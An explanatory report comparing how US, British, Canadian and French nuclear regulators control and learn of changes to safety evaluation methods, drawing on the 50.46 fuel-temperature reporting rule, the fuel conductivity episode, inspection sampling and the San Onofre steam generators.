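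## How must changes and errors in a method be reported?

Section 50.46, rather than Section 50.59, covers one of the most important calculations in a reactor's safety analysis, which predicts how hot the fuel gets when the reactor loses its cooling water. Section 50.46 also contains the strictest reporting duty in the American rules for a method of evaluation. The licensee must estimate the effect of every change to the method and every error in it, and tell the NRC about each one that affects the calculated temperature, however slightly.

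### What the rule covers

When a large pipe breaks, the reactor's water flashes into steam and escapes while the fuel keeps giving off heat. Emergency systems inject more water, but the fuel's metal cladding heats up until that water reaches it. eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* limits the cladding's calculated peak temperature to 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). It also limits how much of the cladding may oxidize (17% of its thickness) and how much hydrogen the hot metal may produce.

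Licensees may calculate the peak in two ways. The older way is to build a model with the features that Appendix K of the regulations prescribes. The NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling Systems; Revisions to Acceptance Criteria* (1988) also allowed a realistic model, which engineers compare with experiments and which includes an allowance for its uncertainty.

The rule calls either of these an "evaluation model". The term includes the computer programs, the assumptions, the parameter values and the procedure for handling the programs' inputs and outputs. An engineer who processes a program's output differently has therefore changed the model, even if the program is the same. The rule also covers mistakes in applying a sound model to a particular plant.

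The NRC proposed replacing these criteria in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014). But the eCFR text of 17 July 2026 lists no amendment after August 2007, so the older reporting duty was still in force on that date.

### Adding up the changes

A change or error is "significant" if it moves the peak temperature by more than 50 °F (28 °C) from the last acceptable model's figure for the worst accident. Smaller changes and errors are significant together if their sizes add up to more than 50 °F, with rises and falls both counted as positive.

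Suppose a licensee corrects one mistake and the peak rises by 30 °F. It then corrects another and the peak falls by 25 °F.

| Correction | Effect on the peak | Net change so far | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +30 °F | +30 °F | 30 °F |
| Second | −25 °F | +5 °F | 55 °F |

The peak has moved by only 5 °F, but the sum is 55 °F, so the licensee must report within 30 days. If the sum had been 50 °F or less, the licensee could have waited to report both corrections in the annual report.

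With the 30-day report, the licensee must propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action to show compliance. NRC staff then set the schedule within 60 days, unless the plant already has an approved system for scheduling such work. If a correction of any size takes the plant over a limit, it is a reportable event, and the licensee must also propose immediate steps to restore compliance. For example, this would apply to a correction of +15 °F at a plant with a calculated peak of 2,190 °F.

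The regulation doesn't explain why it adds absolute values, but several reasons are apparent. The net change gives the best current estimate of the temperature, while the absolute sum roughly measures how much the model has changed since the NRC accepted it. Two errors that cancel in one accident may not cancel in another, such as one with a break in a different pipe or older fuel. The estimated effect of either error may also be wrong. If only the net change counted, a licensee that found an error whose correction raised the calculated temperature would have a motive to look for an offsetting one before it had to report. The sum also catches gradual changes that section 50.59 can miss, since nine corrections of −6 °F add up to 54 °F.

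Two errors in the model used for Duke Energy's three Oconee reactors in South Carolina almost entirely cancelled each other out. Miller (2013), in *Response to NRC RAI regarding 10 CFR 50.46 Notification of Change*, enclosed an account by AREVA, which supplied the model. AREVA's engineers were analysing another plant when they found a mathematical error in how the model calculated when emergency water stops escaping and starts to refill the vessel. Correcting it lowered the peak temperature at plants like Oconee by about 80 °F. They also found that the model left out a metal structure above the core that worsens the cooling of the fuel beneath it. They estimated that including the structure raised the peak by 80 °F, so the net change was roughly zero.

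Duke reported both in March 2012. Each was over 50 °F and so significant by itself. The NRC asked for the analysis behind each figure and asked why Duke had offered no schedule for a new analysis. AREVA's detailed calculations had shown the metal structure raising temperatures by 3 to 26 °F, and AREVA had used 80 °F to cover them all. A year after its first questions, the NRC asked whether results from one plant layout held for another, and whether AREVA had assumed the right part of the core to be the hottest. If Duke had reported only a net change of zero, the NRC would have had very little to ask about.

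### The fuel models that left out an effect

Nuclear fuel conducts heat less well as it burns, because radiation damages the ceramic pellets, fission products build up in them, and they crack. At the same power, the centre of an old pellet is therefore hotter than a model based on fresh fuel predicts, and the fuel holds more heat when an accident begins. A model that omits this effect can underestimate the peak temperature of the cladding.

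Several older models did ignore the fuel's loss of conductivity. Paul Clifford of the NRC staff explained why in *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Thermal Hydraulic Phenomena Subcommittee* (2013), a meeting transcript. When the NRC approved those models, the test data were inconclusive. The best public measurements of temperature inside working fuel came from Halden, a research reactor in Norway. Before 1990, they covered burnup (the energy that fuel has already produced) only up to about 40 gigawatt-days per tonne of uranium. Licences later allowed 62. During the 1990s, Halden tested fuel at higher burnups, and the results showed that the loss of conductivity was real.

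The models had looked more accurate than they were because engineers had tuned them. Engineers could measure how much gas had escaped from the pellets in fuel from commercial reactors. A model that underestimated the fuel's temperature would predict too little gas, so they raised the modeled rate at which gas moved through the pellet until the prediction matched the measurement. This corrected the gas prediction but left the predicted temperature too low. The two errors offset each other, and nobody could add them up under section 50.46 because neither had yet been reported as an error.

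The NRC alerted the industry on 8 October 2009 through Information Notice 2009-23, a type of notice that requires no reply. According to an NRC news release of 17 February 2012, Westinghouse told the agency in December 2011 that an analysis for one plant had shown a possible rise of more than 100 °F, twice the threshold. On 13 December the NRC issued a second notice, warning that some plants might exceed 2,200 °F once they accounted for the effect.

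On 16 February 2012 the NRC wrote to demand answers from the operators of 11 reactors who used Westinghouse's realistic models and had reported peaks above 2,000 °F. Its letter about Byron 2 and Braidwood 2, both with a reported peak of 2,041 °F, said the models' uncertainty assessments were in error. Lyon (2012), in *10 CFR 50.54(f) Letter Courtesy Copies RE Thermal Conductivity Degradation*, told the operator of another plant that the answers would help staff decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke licences. The operators of the 11 reactors had until 19 March to reply. The NRC also sent copies, for information, to the operators of another 23 plants that used Westinghouse's models.

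By February 2013 the agency had received 50 to 60 reports, and Chris Jackson of the NRC staff told the committee that the estimated effects ranged from zero to 200 or 300 degrees. One estimate was larger. Indiana and Michigan Power's *D. C. Cook Nuclear Plant Updated Final Safety Analysis Report* gives these figures for Unit 1, one of the 11 reactors.

| Step | Temperature |
|---|---|
| Peak in the original analysis | 2,128 °F |
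| Loss of conductivity, together with the decline in peak power as fuel ages | +384 °F |
| Changed design inputs for how the plant operates | −381 °F |
| Peak for comparison with the limit | 2,131 °F |

Without the third line, the total would be 2,512 °F, far over the limit. The 381 °F came from new assumptions about the plant's operation, not from a correction to the model, so adding the two figures would not give the rule's sum. The new assumptions may be proper, since an original analysis can assume harsher conditions than the plant ever sees. But the plant must now stay within them to comply, and someone who compared only the first and last lines would think that almost nothing had happened.

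Replacing the faulty models took much longer than reporting the error. Jackson said that an effect of 20 °F did not justify making a plant act before 2016 or 2017, though one of 200 °F might. Several utilities had promised new analyses for 2015 to 2017, but his colleague Ben Parks pointed out that they could push those dates back. In the spring of 2022, ten years after the letter, a new analysis was replacing Byron 2's existing ones for large and small breaks, according to an annual report from Constellation Energy Generation to the NRC.

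Clifford said the root cause was the use of old models well beyond the conditions they were suited to. He added that the NRC found it hard to withdraw an approval, partly because plants' technical specifications cited the models by name. Those citations stop a licensee from introducing an unreviewed method, but in this case they also helped keep an outdated one in use.

As a remedy, the staff had attached a condition to their approval of PRIME, General Electric's newer fuel model. Every five years the company must identify any new data and show that the model's predictions and uncertainties still hold. Sam Armijo, a committee member, feared "perpetual requalification" and a lot of trivial paperwork. His colleague William Shack replied that if the new data agreed with the old, the company would only have to write a letter saying so. Michael Corradini doubted that early warnings would help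 much if the NRC then took years to review a corrected model. Based on the evidence from Byron, his objection seems stronger to me than Armijo's.

The condition addresses a gap in section 50.46, which requires a licensee to report errors it discovers but sets no timetable for looking for them. Armijo asked how long people had known about the loss of conductivity, "10, 15 years?"

### Summaries, defects and accuracy

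Reporting duties are lighter for other methods of evaluation. Under the NRC's 2001 guidance, when a licensee makes changes under section 50.59 without approval, its periodic summary need only briefly describe each change and summarize the evaluation. The guidance does not require the old and new results side by side, or a running total. It does similarly bar licensees from offsetting changes against each other when they evaluate them. A licensee may not use a change that adds conservatism to keep another change from NRC review, and it must consider a new method separately from changes to the plant. However, the summary might not let the NRC check this, and it leaves out changes that the licensee screened out.

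Part 21 of the NRC's regulations requires suppliers as well as licensees to notify the agency of a defect in a "basic component" if the defect could create a substantial safety hazard. A calculation can be a basic component. For example, Westinghouse (2011) alerted customers to problems with its calculation of the steam and energy that a broken pipe releases into the containment building, and called the calculation a basic component. A supplier that cannot judge what a fault means for a particular plant must pass the information on so that the plant's licensee can.

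This makes Part 21 useful when one vendor's mistake affects many plants. But it has no numerical trigger like the 50 °F in section 50.46, and Jackson told the NRC committee that people interpret "error" and "important to safety" in different ways. It also doesn't cover a switch between two sound methods. If the invented plant's result falls from 92 to 78 because the licensee has adopted a better model, the licensee has no defect to report.

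Section 50.9 requires that the information a licensee submits to the NRC, and any record the rules require it to keep, be complete and accurate in all material respects. A false evaluation in a plant's own files can therefore break the rule even if the licensee never sends it to anyone. When a licensee identifies information as having significant implications for public health and safety, it must also notify the NRC within two working days, unless another rule already requires a report. This duty applies only once the licensee has recognized the information's significance, so it would not have revealed the conductivity problem any sooner at a plant whose engineers had not seen its importance.

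For the invented plant, these duties would work out as follows.

| What happens | Section 50.59 summary | Part 21 | Section 50.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The licensee revises its method, gets 91.8 and evaluates the change | A brief description within 24 months | No report | The description must be accurate |
| The licensee screens the change out | No entry | No report | No separate notice |
| The vendor finds a mistake that could create a substantial safety hazard | No entry for the mistake itself | A report of the defect | No separate notice if Part 21 already requires one |
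| The licensee uses the new method but tells the NRC that it used the old one | No honest entry | No report unless there is also a defect | A violation, but no automatic notice |

In the last case, the licensee has broken section 50.9 and may face enforcement, but the NRC will learn of it only if someone comes forward or an inspector compares the statement with the calculation behind it.

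## How do Britain, Canada and France control method changes?

American licensees all apply the same list of criteria to a proposed change. Britain and Canada rely more on procedures that each licensee writes. The regulator examines these procedures, can forbid changes to them, and holds licensees to them. In France, the more important changes need the regulator's authorisation, and the licensee only has to declare the others.

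The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes nuclear safety standards, sets a common minimum. Under Requirement 11 of its standard on operating nuclear plants, SSR-2/2, the operator must have a programme to identify, screen, evaluate, authorise and record modifications, including changes to procedures and documents as well as to equipment. The IAEA's guide on plant modifications, SSG-71, recommends more scrutiny for changes that matter more to safety. Each country decides which changes its regulator must approve.

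### A new way of finding cracks

Suppose a licensee looks for cracks in the welds of a thick coolant pipe by sending high-frequency sound into the steel. A crack reflects some of the sound, and technicians estimate its depth from the echo. Under the old procedure, they record every crack at least 3 mm deep. Under a new procedure, which is twice as fast, they record only cracks at least 5 mm deep. At one shutdown they use the old procedure and record four cracks, all between 3 and 5 mm deep and growing very slowly. At the next they use the new procedure and record none, although the cracks are still there.

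The new procedure may still be a good one, since a faster scan exposes the technicians to less radiation. Whether it is safe depends on how fast cracks can grow. If the pipe can tolerate a 10 mm crack and cracks may grow by up to 3 mm between shutdowns, a crack that the old procedure just missed could reach 6 mm before the next examination, and one that the new procedure just missed could reach 8 mm. Both are within the limit. If cracks may grow by 6 mm, the figures are 9 mm and 11 mm, so the new procedure could miss a crack that then exceeds the limit before the next examination. Somebody needs to do this calculation before the technicians change procedures.

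In the United States, the licensee would need the NRC's prior agreement if the new procedure departed from the engineering code that section 50.55a makes binding. If the code allowed both procedures, the licensee might record the change only in the plant's files.

### Britain's "adequate arrangements"

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to British nuclear site licences. Condition 22, in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), requires the licensee to "make and implement adequate arrangements" to control any modification or experiment that may affect safety. Condition 28 requires, in nearly the same words, arrangements for the regular examination, inspection, maintenance and testing of plant. The arrangements are the licensee's own written system for deciding who may propose a change, who must check it and who signs it off.

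ONR's *LC 28*, a March 2026 guide for inspectors, explains that most licence conditions set a goal and let the licensee decide what arrangements to make. A licensee can therefore breach a condition by writing a poor procedure or by ignoring a good one. Either breach is an offence, as the British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing (BINDT) points out.

ONR decides what counts as adequate. *LC22*, its April 2026 guide to condition 22, tells inspectors to expect a grading system, a safety assessment before any change takes effect, and an up-to-date register of current and planned modifications. The arrangements should also ensure that the licensee updates its safety case, instructions and training to match. Licensees can read the guides too, and ONR acknowledges on its *Technical inspection guides (TIGs)* page that they show what it expects. The revision notes in both 2026 guides describe mainly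 shortening and reformatting, so these editions have not changed the system much.

Condition 22 covers a very wide range of changes. A "modification" means any alteration to buildings, plants, operations, processes or safety cases, and "operations" includes examination and testing. The new ultrasonic procedure is therefore a modification, and so is a new calculation in the safety case. Criterion (viii) of section 50.59, by contrast, covers only calculations. The main limit on condition 22 is the phrase "which may affect safety", and the licensee is the first to decide whether a change might.

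### Grading a change by what could go wrong

The licensee must grade each modification by its importance to safety. ONR's guide to condition 22 describes four categories that inspectors may find in a licensee's arrangements.

| Category | What could happen if the change were badly conceived or carried out | ONR's usual part |
|---|---|---|
| 1/A | A substantial increase in radiological risk, for example a dose above 5 mSv outside the site | Approves the change beforehand |
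| 2/B | A significant but less serious increase in risk, mainly on the site | Receives information about the change |
| 3/C | A minor hazard inside a building | Normally none |
| 4/D | No effect on nuclear safety, and at most a hazard in the immediate work area | Normally none |

A dose of 5 mSv is about twice what an average person receives from natural sources in a year.

Under the American criteria, engineers judge what effect a change will have, so one who believes in the new ultrasonic procedure could honestly answer that it will not make a broken pipe more likely. British licensees grade a change on the assumption that the engineer is wrong, and inspectors check that they have also assumed no safety system would limit the harm. If technicians missed a deep crack in a main coolant pipe, the pipe could break, and without emergency cooling the reactor could release a lot of radioactivity.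 The procedure would therefore be in category 1/A, while the same procedure on a minor water pipe might belong in 3/C.

This suits measurement methods well. A bad method causes harm by giving wrong readings that look right, so its author's confidence is poor evidence that the change is harmless.

A licensee can sometimes get a change placed in a lower category. ONR accepts that some arrangements give limited credit for existing safety systems, provided the licensee has shown that these work and that the change doesn't affect them. A licensee that took credit for emergency cooling could perhaps move the pipe procedure down a category. It could also split one large change into several small ones. Inspectors have instructions to check whether changes have been split inappropriately and to consider the combined effect of modifications, which should help them catch the slow drift that section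 50.59 can miss. But the guide contains no running total like the one in section 50.46, so an inspector has to notice the drift.

### Second opinions inside the company

For more important modifications, ONR expects an independent assessment by people in the licensee's organisation who did not develop the proposal. These assessors could ask for a parallel run of the old and new ultrasonic procedures on the same weld, or redo the crack growth calculation. ONR explains in the guide that "inadequate internal challenge and advice has been a contributory factor in major accidents."

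The most significant proposals also go to the licensee's nuclear safety committee. Under condition 13, the committee must have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the licensee's operation. A meeting needs five members, including an independent one. The licensee must send ONR a full record of the discussion within 14 days, and must tell ONR as soon as practicable if it intends to reject the committee's advice. ONR could therefore learn about the ultrasonic procedure from the committee's minutes even if nobody had asked ONR to approve it.

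The licensee appoints the committee, although ONR can object to a member. The licensee also grades each change, and the grade largely determines whether the committee sees it. An independent assessor may therefore have no chance to correct a bad proposal if the licensee gives it the wrong grade.

### How ONR locks a procedure

ONR can require a licensee to submit any part of its arrangements for approval. Once ONR has approved that part, the licensee needs its approval to alter it. Japan's regulator has a comparable power over each plant's operational safety programme. ONR's approval covers the rules for making a change, not the technical method itself. For example, if the approved arrangements included independent assessment, the licensee could not drop that step to get its ultrasonic procedure into use sooner, but it could adopt the procedure after completing the assessment.

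Condition 28 also lets ONR approve parts of the maintenance schedule, which lists the examinations and tests a plant needs and how often it needs them. At reactor sites, ONR currently approves only the preface to the schedule, which fixes how long a reactor may run between periodic shutdowns. The licensee can change the main schedule through its own arrangements. The division is nearly the reverse at American plants with a surveillance frequency control programme, where the test stays in the licence but the licensee may revise the interval.

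ONR has other powers that could expose a poor method. It can halt a modification and, where the licensee's arrangements divide the modification into stages, require its consent before a stage begins. According to ONR's guide to its permissions, the licensee can pass such a hold point only with formal written consent. Under condition 29, ONR can specify extra tests after consulting the licensee, and the licensee must give ONR the results. ONR could use this power to have the weld scanned again under the old procedure.

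Condition 30 lets ONR require its consent before a reactor restarts after a periodic shutdown. In March 2026, inspectors examined how Torness, a nuclear power station in Scotland, was carrying out its structural inspections during such a shutdown. According to ONR's *Torness* (2026), one aim of the visit was to gather evidence for a decision on a licence instrument. An inspection like this gives ONR a good chance of finding a new ultrasonic procedure before the reactor runs again, if the inspector picks a weld examined with it or asks what has changed.

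### Canada's handbook and its duty to notify

In June 2025, staff of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) proposed a four-page licence for Darlington, a four-reactor station in Ontario. The draft handbook that explains the licence is 175 pages long. Both are in CNSC's *A Licence Renewal* (2025), a submission from the staff to the commissioners. The staff recommended a 30-year licence for the operator, Ontario Power Generation (OPG), but the licence that began on 1 December 2025 lasts 20 years, according to OPG's *Our nuclear operating licences*.

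Under the proposed licence, Ontario Power Generation (OPG) must operate within the licensing basis unless the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) approves otherwise. The licensing basis includes the law, the licence, the documents the licence cites, and the safety measures in OPG's application and supporting documents. OPG must notify CNSC staff when it changes those measures in a way that affects the licensing basis.

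For each licence condition, the handbook gives the criteria that staff use to check compliance and lists the OPG documents whose changes require written notice. OPG must send some revised documents before it implements the change, typically at least 30 days ahead, and may send others when the change takes effect. In the draft, OPG would have to submit a new version of the plant survey in advance, but could submit a new version of its equipment surveillance programme on the day it came into use. Each notice must give the reason for the change and explain why OPG thinks the change stays within the licensing basis. If OPG can't confirm this, it needs the Commission's approval.

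OPG must also "opt for disclosure" and tell the regulator's staff beforehand if it isn't immediately obvious that a planned change fits the licensing basis. The handbook's examples of changes that merit notice include departures from established methods, even when no listed document changes. In the United States, by contrast, a licensee with doubts about a change works through the section 50.59 criteria and may settle the question in its own files.

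Stricter control would apply if the ultrasonic procedure departed from Darlington's periodic inspection programme. OPG bases the programme on a Canadian engineering standard, and the handbook specifies the 2014 edition, with certain clauses from 2019. OPG plans to comply fully with the 2023 edition by November 2029. CNSC staff have accepted the programme documents, and OPG must get their acceptance of any planned departure before it carries out the affected inspections. If technicians have to depart from the programme during an inspection, OPG explains why in the inspection report afterwards.

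If the accepted programme says that technicians will record cracks from 3 mm, CNSC staff will therefore hear about the 5 mm threshold before anyone uses it. If the programme only cites the standard, and both procedures comply with it, OPG has to judge whether the change needs notice. The draft handbook leaves out details that are irrelevant to safety measures, so a licensee could argue that a change needs no notice, but it would be hard to call a threshold irrelevant if it determines whether technicians record a crack.

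Canada also requires OPG to report test results that challenge a model used in its safety evaluations. American licensees had no equivalent duty when the Halden tests contradicted their fuel models. The Canadian model predicts the fracture resistance of the metal pressure tubes that hold a reactor's fuel. These tubes absorb hydrogen as they age and become easier to fracture. CNSC staff accepted the model's second revision only for hydrogen levels up to 100 parts per million near the front end of the tube and 140 in the rest. Whenever a test result challenges the model's lower prediction bound, OPG must assess the effect on the safety evaluations that rely on the model and send the assessment to the CNSC, even if it has not concluded that the model is wrong.

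CNSC staff write the handbook, and commissioners see much of the detail only if they ask for it, as they sometimes do. In CNSC's *CMD 25-M39* (2025), for example, staff follow the Commission's instructions to report back on compliance criteria in the handbook for new reactors at the Darlington site. Outsiders can see which OPG documents require notice but can't always read them, because some contain commercial or security-related information.

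### Authorisation or declaration in France

Under French nuclear law, a licensee needs a new government authorisation for substantial changes. For "notable" modifications, the tier below, the licensee must either obtain the regulator's authorisation or submit a declaration, depending on the modification's importance. By submitting a declaration, the licensee informs the regulator without requesting a decision. The licensee controls lesser changes internally.

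France created its nuclear regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR), in 2025 by merging its nuclear safety authority with the institute that advised it. ASNR's review of the 2025 rules (ASNR, 2026) describes a continuing reorganisation under a law of 21 May 2024.

Article R. 593-58 of the French environment code governs authorisations for notable modifications. In a decision on delegated powers, ASNR (2026) groups these authorisations with approvals of revised general operating rules, which set out how the licensee will run the installation. A change to a procedure can therefore need authorisation even if the equipment stays the same. Whether a change to the ultrasonic procedure needs it depends largely on whether the operating rules or other authorised documents describe the examination, and in how much detail. ASNR also approves the organisations that inspect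 nuclear pressure equipment, so an outside inspector may see the procedure too.

The two routes differ in speed as well as scrutiny. In another delegation decision, of 30 July 2026, ASNR (2026) referred to extensions of up to six months to the review period for an authorisation request. A licensee that wants to use the faster scan at its next shutdown has an obvious reason to conclude that a declaration is enough. But if it submits one, ASNR at least knows that the procedure has changed and can ask questions.

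France was also considering a new decree in the summer of 2026. Global Chance (2026), a French association critical of nuclear policy, objected that the decree's title suggested it was about small reactors when the text applied to every major nuclear installation. The decree's first article covers how applicants describe a project's environmental effects, so it does not appear to change which modifications need authorisation and which need only a declaration.

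### What each regulator would know

The ultrasonic procedure would reach the four regulators as follows.

| Country | When the regulator would know before use | When it might learn later or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The procedure departs from the binding code | The code allows it and the licensee keeps the change in its files |
| Britain | The licensee grades it 1/A, or grades it 2/B and informs ONR in advance | The licensee gives it a low grade and no inspector samples it |
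| Canada | It departs from the accepted inspection programme, or its place in the licensing basis is doubtful | The licensee sees no doubt and changes no listed document |
| France | It needs authorisation | The licensee treats it as an internal matter |

In all four countries, an ultrasonic procedure can change without the regulator's knowledge if the licensee decides the change is small enough.

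### Predictable criteria and wide coverage

Fixed criteria make outcomes predictable. Engineers at two American plants apply the same eight tests to the same change, and an inspector who disagrees can name the test they got wrong. Two British licensees may grade the same change differently, and ONR accepts that sites with lower hazards may use different criteria. A company selling the ultrasonic procedure to several British licensees would have to satisfy each one's arrangements.

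The American list is less predictable in practice than it looks, because engineers can disagree about how to apply its terms. It also has no equivalent of criterion (viii) for test methods.

Britain's wider definition closes that gap on paper, but a licensee can include a change in its system without telling ONR. Like section 50.59, the British arrangements depend on the licensee's candour, which is the usual objection to letting licensees write their own. If a manager hides the new ultrasonic procedure, there will be no entry in a British register and no evaluation in an American file, and inspectors in both countries would have to find it some other way.

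The British system does more than the American one to protect against a licensee that is honest but mistaken. It grades each change on the assumption that the engineers have made an error, and for important changes it requires someone else to look for that error. American plants also have internal reviews, under their quality assurance rules and technical specifications, but section 50.59 itself does not require an independent assessor. This comparison is based on the rules rather than on measured failures, because regulators cannot count changes they never heard about.

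A numerical trigger can take the decision to report away from the plant, which a general duty to have good arrangements cannot do. Under section 50.46, corrections that add up to more than 50 °F require a prompt report even if everyone at the plant thinks they are trivial. The Canadian condition on the fracture model shows that a regulator can put a similar trigger inside a broad duty to disclose. OPG has discretion over many smaller changes, but it must report a test result that challenges the model.

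## How do inspectors find changes that nobody reported?

When a licensee conceals a change, or wrongly decides that it needn't report one, someone else has to find it. An inspector may come across it at the plant or in the files, an employee may report it, or an outsider may notice that the licensee's figures are inconsistent. One well-documented case is San Onofre, a California nuclear plant that closed in 2013 after its new steam generators wore out far too early. *NRC Oversight of Licensee’s Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process To Replace* (2014), an inquiry by the NRC's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, gives the fullest account of the inspections there.

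### Inspectors who stay and inspectors who visit

The NRC stations resident inspectors at each operating plant. They walk round the plant, watch tests and read the problem reports that staff file, so they are well placed to notice a changed test method. A resident who has often watched technicians calibrate a radiation monitor may notice if they start doing it differently. A changed calculation is harder to spot, because an engineer may do the work in a supplier's office and send the plant only the result. Inspectors can also miss things in work they see regularly. One NRC programme manager told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that inspectors can watch an activity every month for years before a different inspector finds something they all missed.

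Specialists from the NRC's regional offices periodically visit licensees to check how they have applied section 50.59. The agency relies heavily on these visits. In 2019 a member of the public worried that letting plants change their computer controls without review could lead to a repeat of what happened with the Boeing 737. NRC (2020) replied that periodic inspections provide assurance that licensees have obtained the amendments they need.

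### How inspectors choose what to check

Inspectors reviewed 18 to 37 of a licensee's decisions every three years under the NRC's *Evaluations of Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2016), an inspection procedure that took effect in January 2017. They chose decisions for their safety significance, risk and complexity, after asking the resident inspectors and the plant's project manager at headquarters for suggestions. The licensee supplied a list of its changes, but the titles seldom show how complicated a change is, so inspectors asked for the files for a number of entries and then narrowed the selection. The NRC calls this a "smart" sample, as opposed to a random one.

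The sample included changes that the licensee had screened out, which make up nearly all of the total. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, American licensees carried out about 475 screenings per reactor per year and only about five full evaluations. An inspector who read only the evaluations would see only changes that the licensee had thought serious enough to study. A change screened out by mistake is also left out of the periodic summary to the NRC, so an inspection may be the agency's only chance to notice it.

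An inspector can look for changes that the licensee left off its list by comparing the list with other records. The NRC's current procedure, *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026), includes a model request for documents that covers the licensee's section 50.59 reviews from the last four years, as well as every calculation, alarm setting and piece of equipment it has revised. If a revised calculation has no matching review, the inspector has reason to ask why, though there may be a good explanation.

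The NRC has reduced the number of these reviews that it requires.

| Procedure in force from | Reviews of section 50.59 decisions | How often | Hours for the whole inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 18 to 37, plus 5 to 15 plant modifications | Every three years | 172–212 |
| January 2017 | 18 to 37 | Every three years | 86–106 |
| July 2025 | 7 to 19, within a wider engineering inspection | Every four years | 357–483 |
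| July 2026 | Optional, within a smaller engineering inspection | Every three years | 175–210 |

The 2025 figures come from the NRC's *Comprehensive Engineering Team Inspection (CETI)* (2025). Its successor allows about five hours for each section 50.59 review, so a team that did nothing else could complete 35 or more. But of the procedure's five example inspection plans, three include one such review and two include none.

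One argument for the new arrangement is that an inspector who spends 40 hours on one emergency generator, tracing its calculations back to their assumptions, may learn more than one who reads eight files for five hours each. Inspection leads should also consider subjects that nobody has reviewed recently at the site. Still, the NRC told the public in 2020 that it was relying on periodic inspection of section 50.59 decisions, and a team can now complete its inspection without reading any of them. An earlier reduction may already have led to fewer findings. The NRC's *Inspection Procedure Assessment Summary and Outline of Proposed Changes* (2019) attributes a drop in findings in 2017 to the recent revision of the procedure.

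### What they check about a method

Suppose the invented plant's calculation includes an allowance for measurement error. The licensee cuts the allowance, which lowers the result from 92 to 78, and screens the revision out as an editorial update. *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), a chapter of the NRC's inspection manual, gives inspectors several ways to challenge that decision.

The inspector would first ask whether the allowance is an input or part of the method. Under the manual, it is part of the method. When a licensee calls a change administrative, inspectors should verify that it didn't affect a method of evaluation. This change did, and the result moved away from the limit, so the licensee needed approval.

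The answer could be different if the allowance appeared only in a supporting document. Under the manual, a document counts as part of the safety analysis report if the report explicitly incorporates it, but not if the report only lists it as a reference. The inspector therefore has to check how the report cites the document. A keyword search isn't enough, because a change to one piece of equipment can affect another that the report describes elsewhere under a different name.

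Inspectors should also understand why the NRC licensed the plant, so they need to read the agency's safety evaluations. Under the 2025 procedure, they compared updated sections of the safety analysis report with the previous revision. That comparison would show the old allowance beside the new one, even if the licensee left the allowance out of its summary of the change.

### What a sample can miss

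Suppose a licensee has made 200 changes since the last inspection, 2 of them flawed, and an inspector picks 20 at random. The chance that the first flawed change is outside the sample is 180/200. If it is, the chance that the second is outside as well is 179/199.

Chance of seeing at least one = 1 − (180/200 × 179/199) ≈ 0.19

So the inspector has about a 19% chance of opening at least one of the flawed files. An inspector who opens a flawed file may still miss the flaw. If the inspector recognises a flaw half the time, the chance of finding one falls to about 10%.

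Real plants make many more decisions. At 480 screenings and evaluations a year, one reactor produces 1,440 in three years. If two of those were flawed, a random sample of 37 would include at least one of them only about 5% of the time. Inspectors may not get another chance to find a change they missed, because the next inspection concentrates on what the licensee has done since.

Inspectors can improve these odds a lot by picking from the changes that look important. If 40 of the 200 changes look important and both flawed ones are among them, an inspector who picks 20 of the 40 has about a 76% chance of seeing at least one. If both are among the other 160, the inspector will see neither. This can happen with revised calculations, which can look like paperwork on a list, while new equipment looks important.

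A clean inspection is therefore weak evidence that a licensee has made no mistakes. Even if 26 of the 200 changes were flawed, a random sample of 20 would miss them all about one time in twenty. Inspection can still influence the changes that inspectors don't pick, because engineers don't know in advance which files they will have to defend.

### New steam generators at San Onofre

San Onofre's Units 2 and 3 each had two steam generators, heat exchangers about 65 feet tall. Hot water from the reactor flowed through thousands of thin tubes and boiled the water around them. The tube walls kept radioactive water out of the steam, so a leaking tube breached one of the plant's barriers against releasing radioactivity.

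The original generators were deteriorating, and in 2004 the licensee, Southern California Edison, ordered replacements from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries for a project it expected to cost about $680 million. In June 2006 it told the NRC that it would install them under section 50.59, without an amendment. This was the usual route, and by 2014, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, 53 of the 65 American plants with steam generators had replaced them this way and 6 had done so after an amendment. The new generators were the same height and width as the old ones, but each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350 and weighed about 24 tons more.

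Southern California Edison finished installing the replacement steam generators at San Onofre in Unit 2 in April 2010 and in Unit 3 in February 2011. On 31 January 2012, operators detected a leak in Unit 3, which Edison estimated at about 75 gallons a day and rising. Edison said operators shut the reactor down before the leak reached the limit in the technical specifications, with no consequences for public health. Inspections then found that tubes had been rubbing against each other and against their supports, and eight tubes failed pressure tests. Unit 2, already shut down for refuelling, also showed unexpected wear. Edison proposed restarting Unit 2 in October 2012, but in June 2013 it announced it would close both reactors permanently.

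### The calculations in dispute

Edison's engineers had screened the replacement and decided that three matters needed a full evaluation. All three were changes of method.

| What the calculation was for | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Stresses in the steam generators | The ANSYS computer program | The ABAQUS computer program |
| Earthquake effects on parts inside the reactor vessel | The method in one technical report | The method in a different report |
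| The effect of thinner tube walls | Three computer programs, with accidents analysed separately | Hand calculations and ANSYS, with accidents combined into one limiting case |

The engineers marked the first seven criteria of section 50.59 as not applicable and answered "no" to criterion (viii), which covers departures from a method. For the first change, they relied on sample problems in which ABAQUS and ANSYS agreed to within 1%.

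That agreement would have mattered if Edison had only altered an element of its existing method, but switching to another method requires the NRC's approval, however close the results. One NRC branch chief who later reviewed the file considered ABAQUS an entirely new method and pointed out that Edison had never discussed whether the NRC had approved it for this use. The programs may well have been equally good, but Edison's evidence didn't show that the new one had that approval.

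The NRC sent a special inspection team in March 2012. The team's July report left ten matters unresolved, including whether Edison had adequately considered two changes of method. In a follow-up report in November, the team closed that item, deciding that neither change had needed a license amendment because the NRC had approved the methods for similar applications at other plants. It recorded a minor violation because Edison's evaluation had given an incorrect reason for not needing an amendment.

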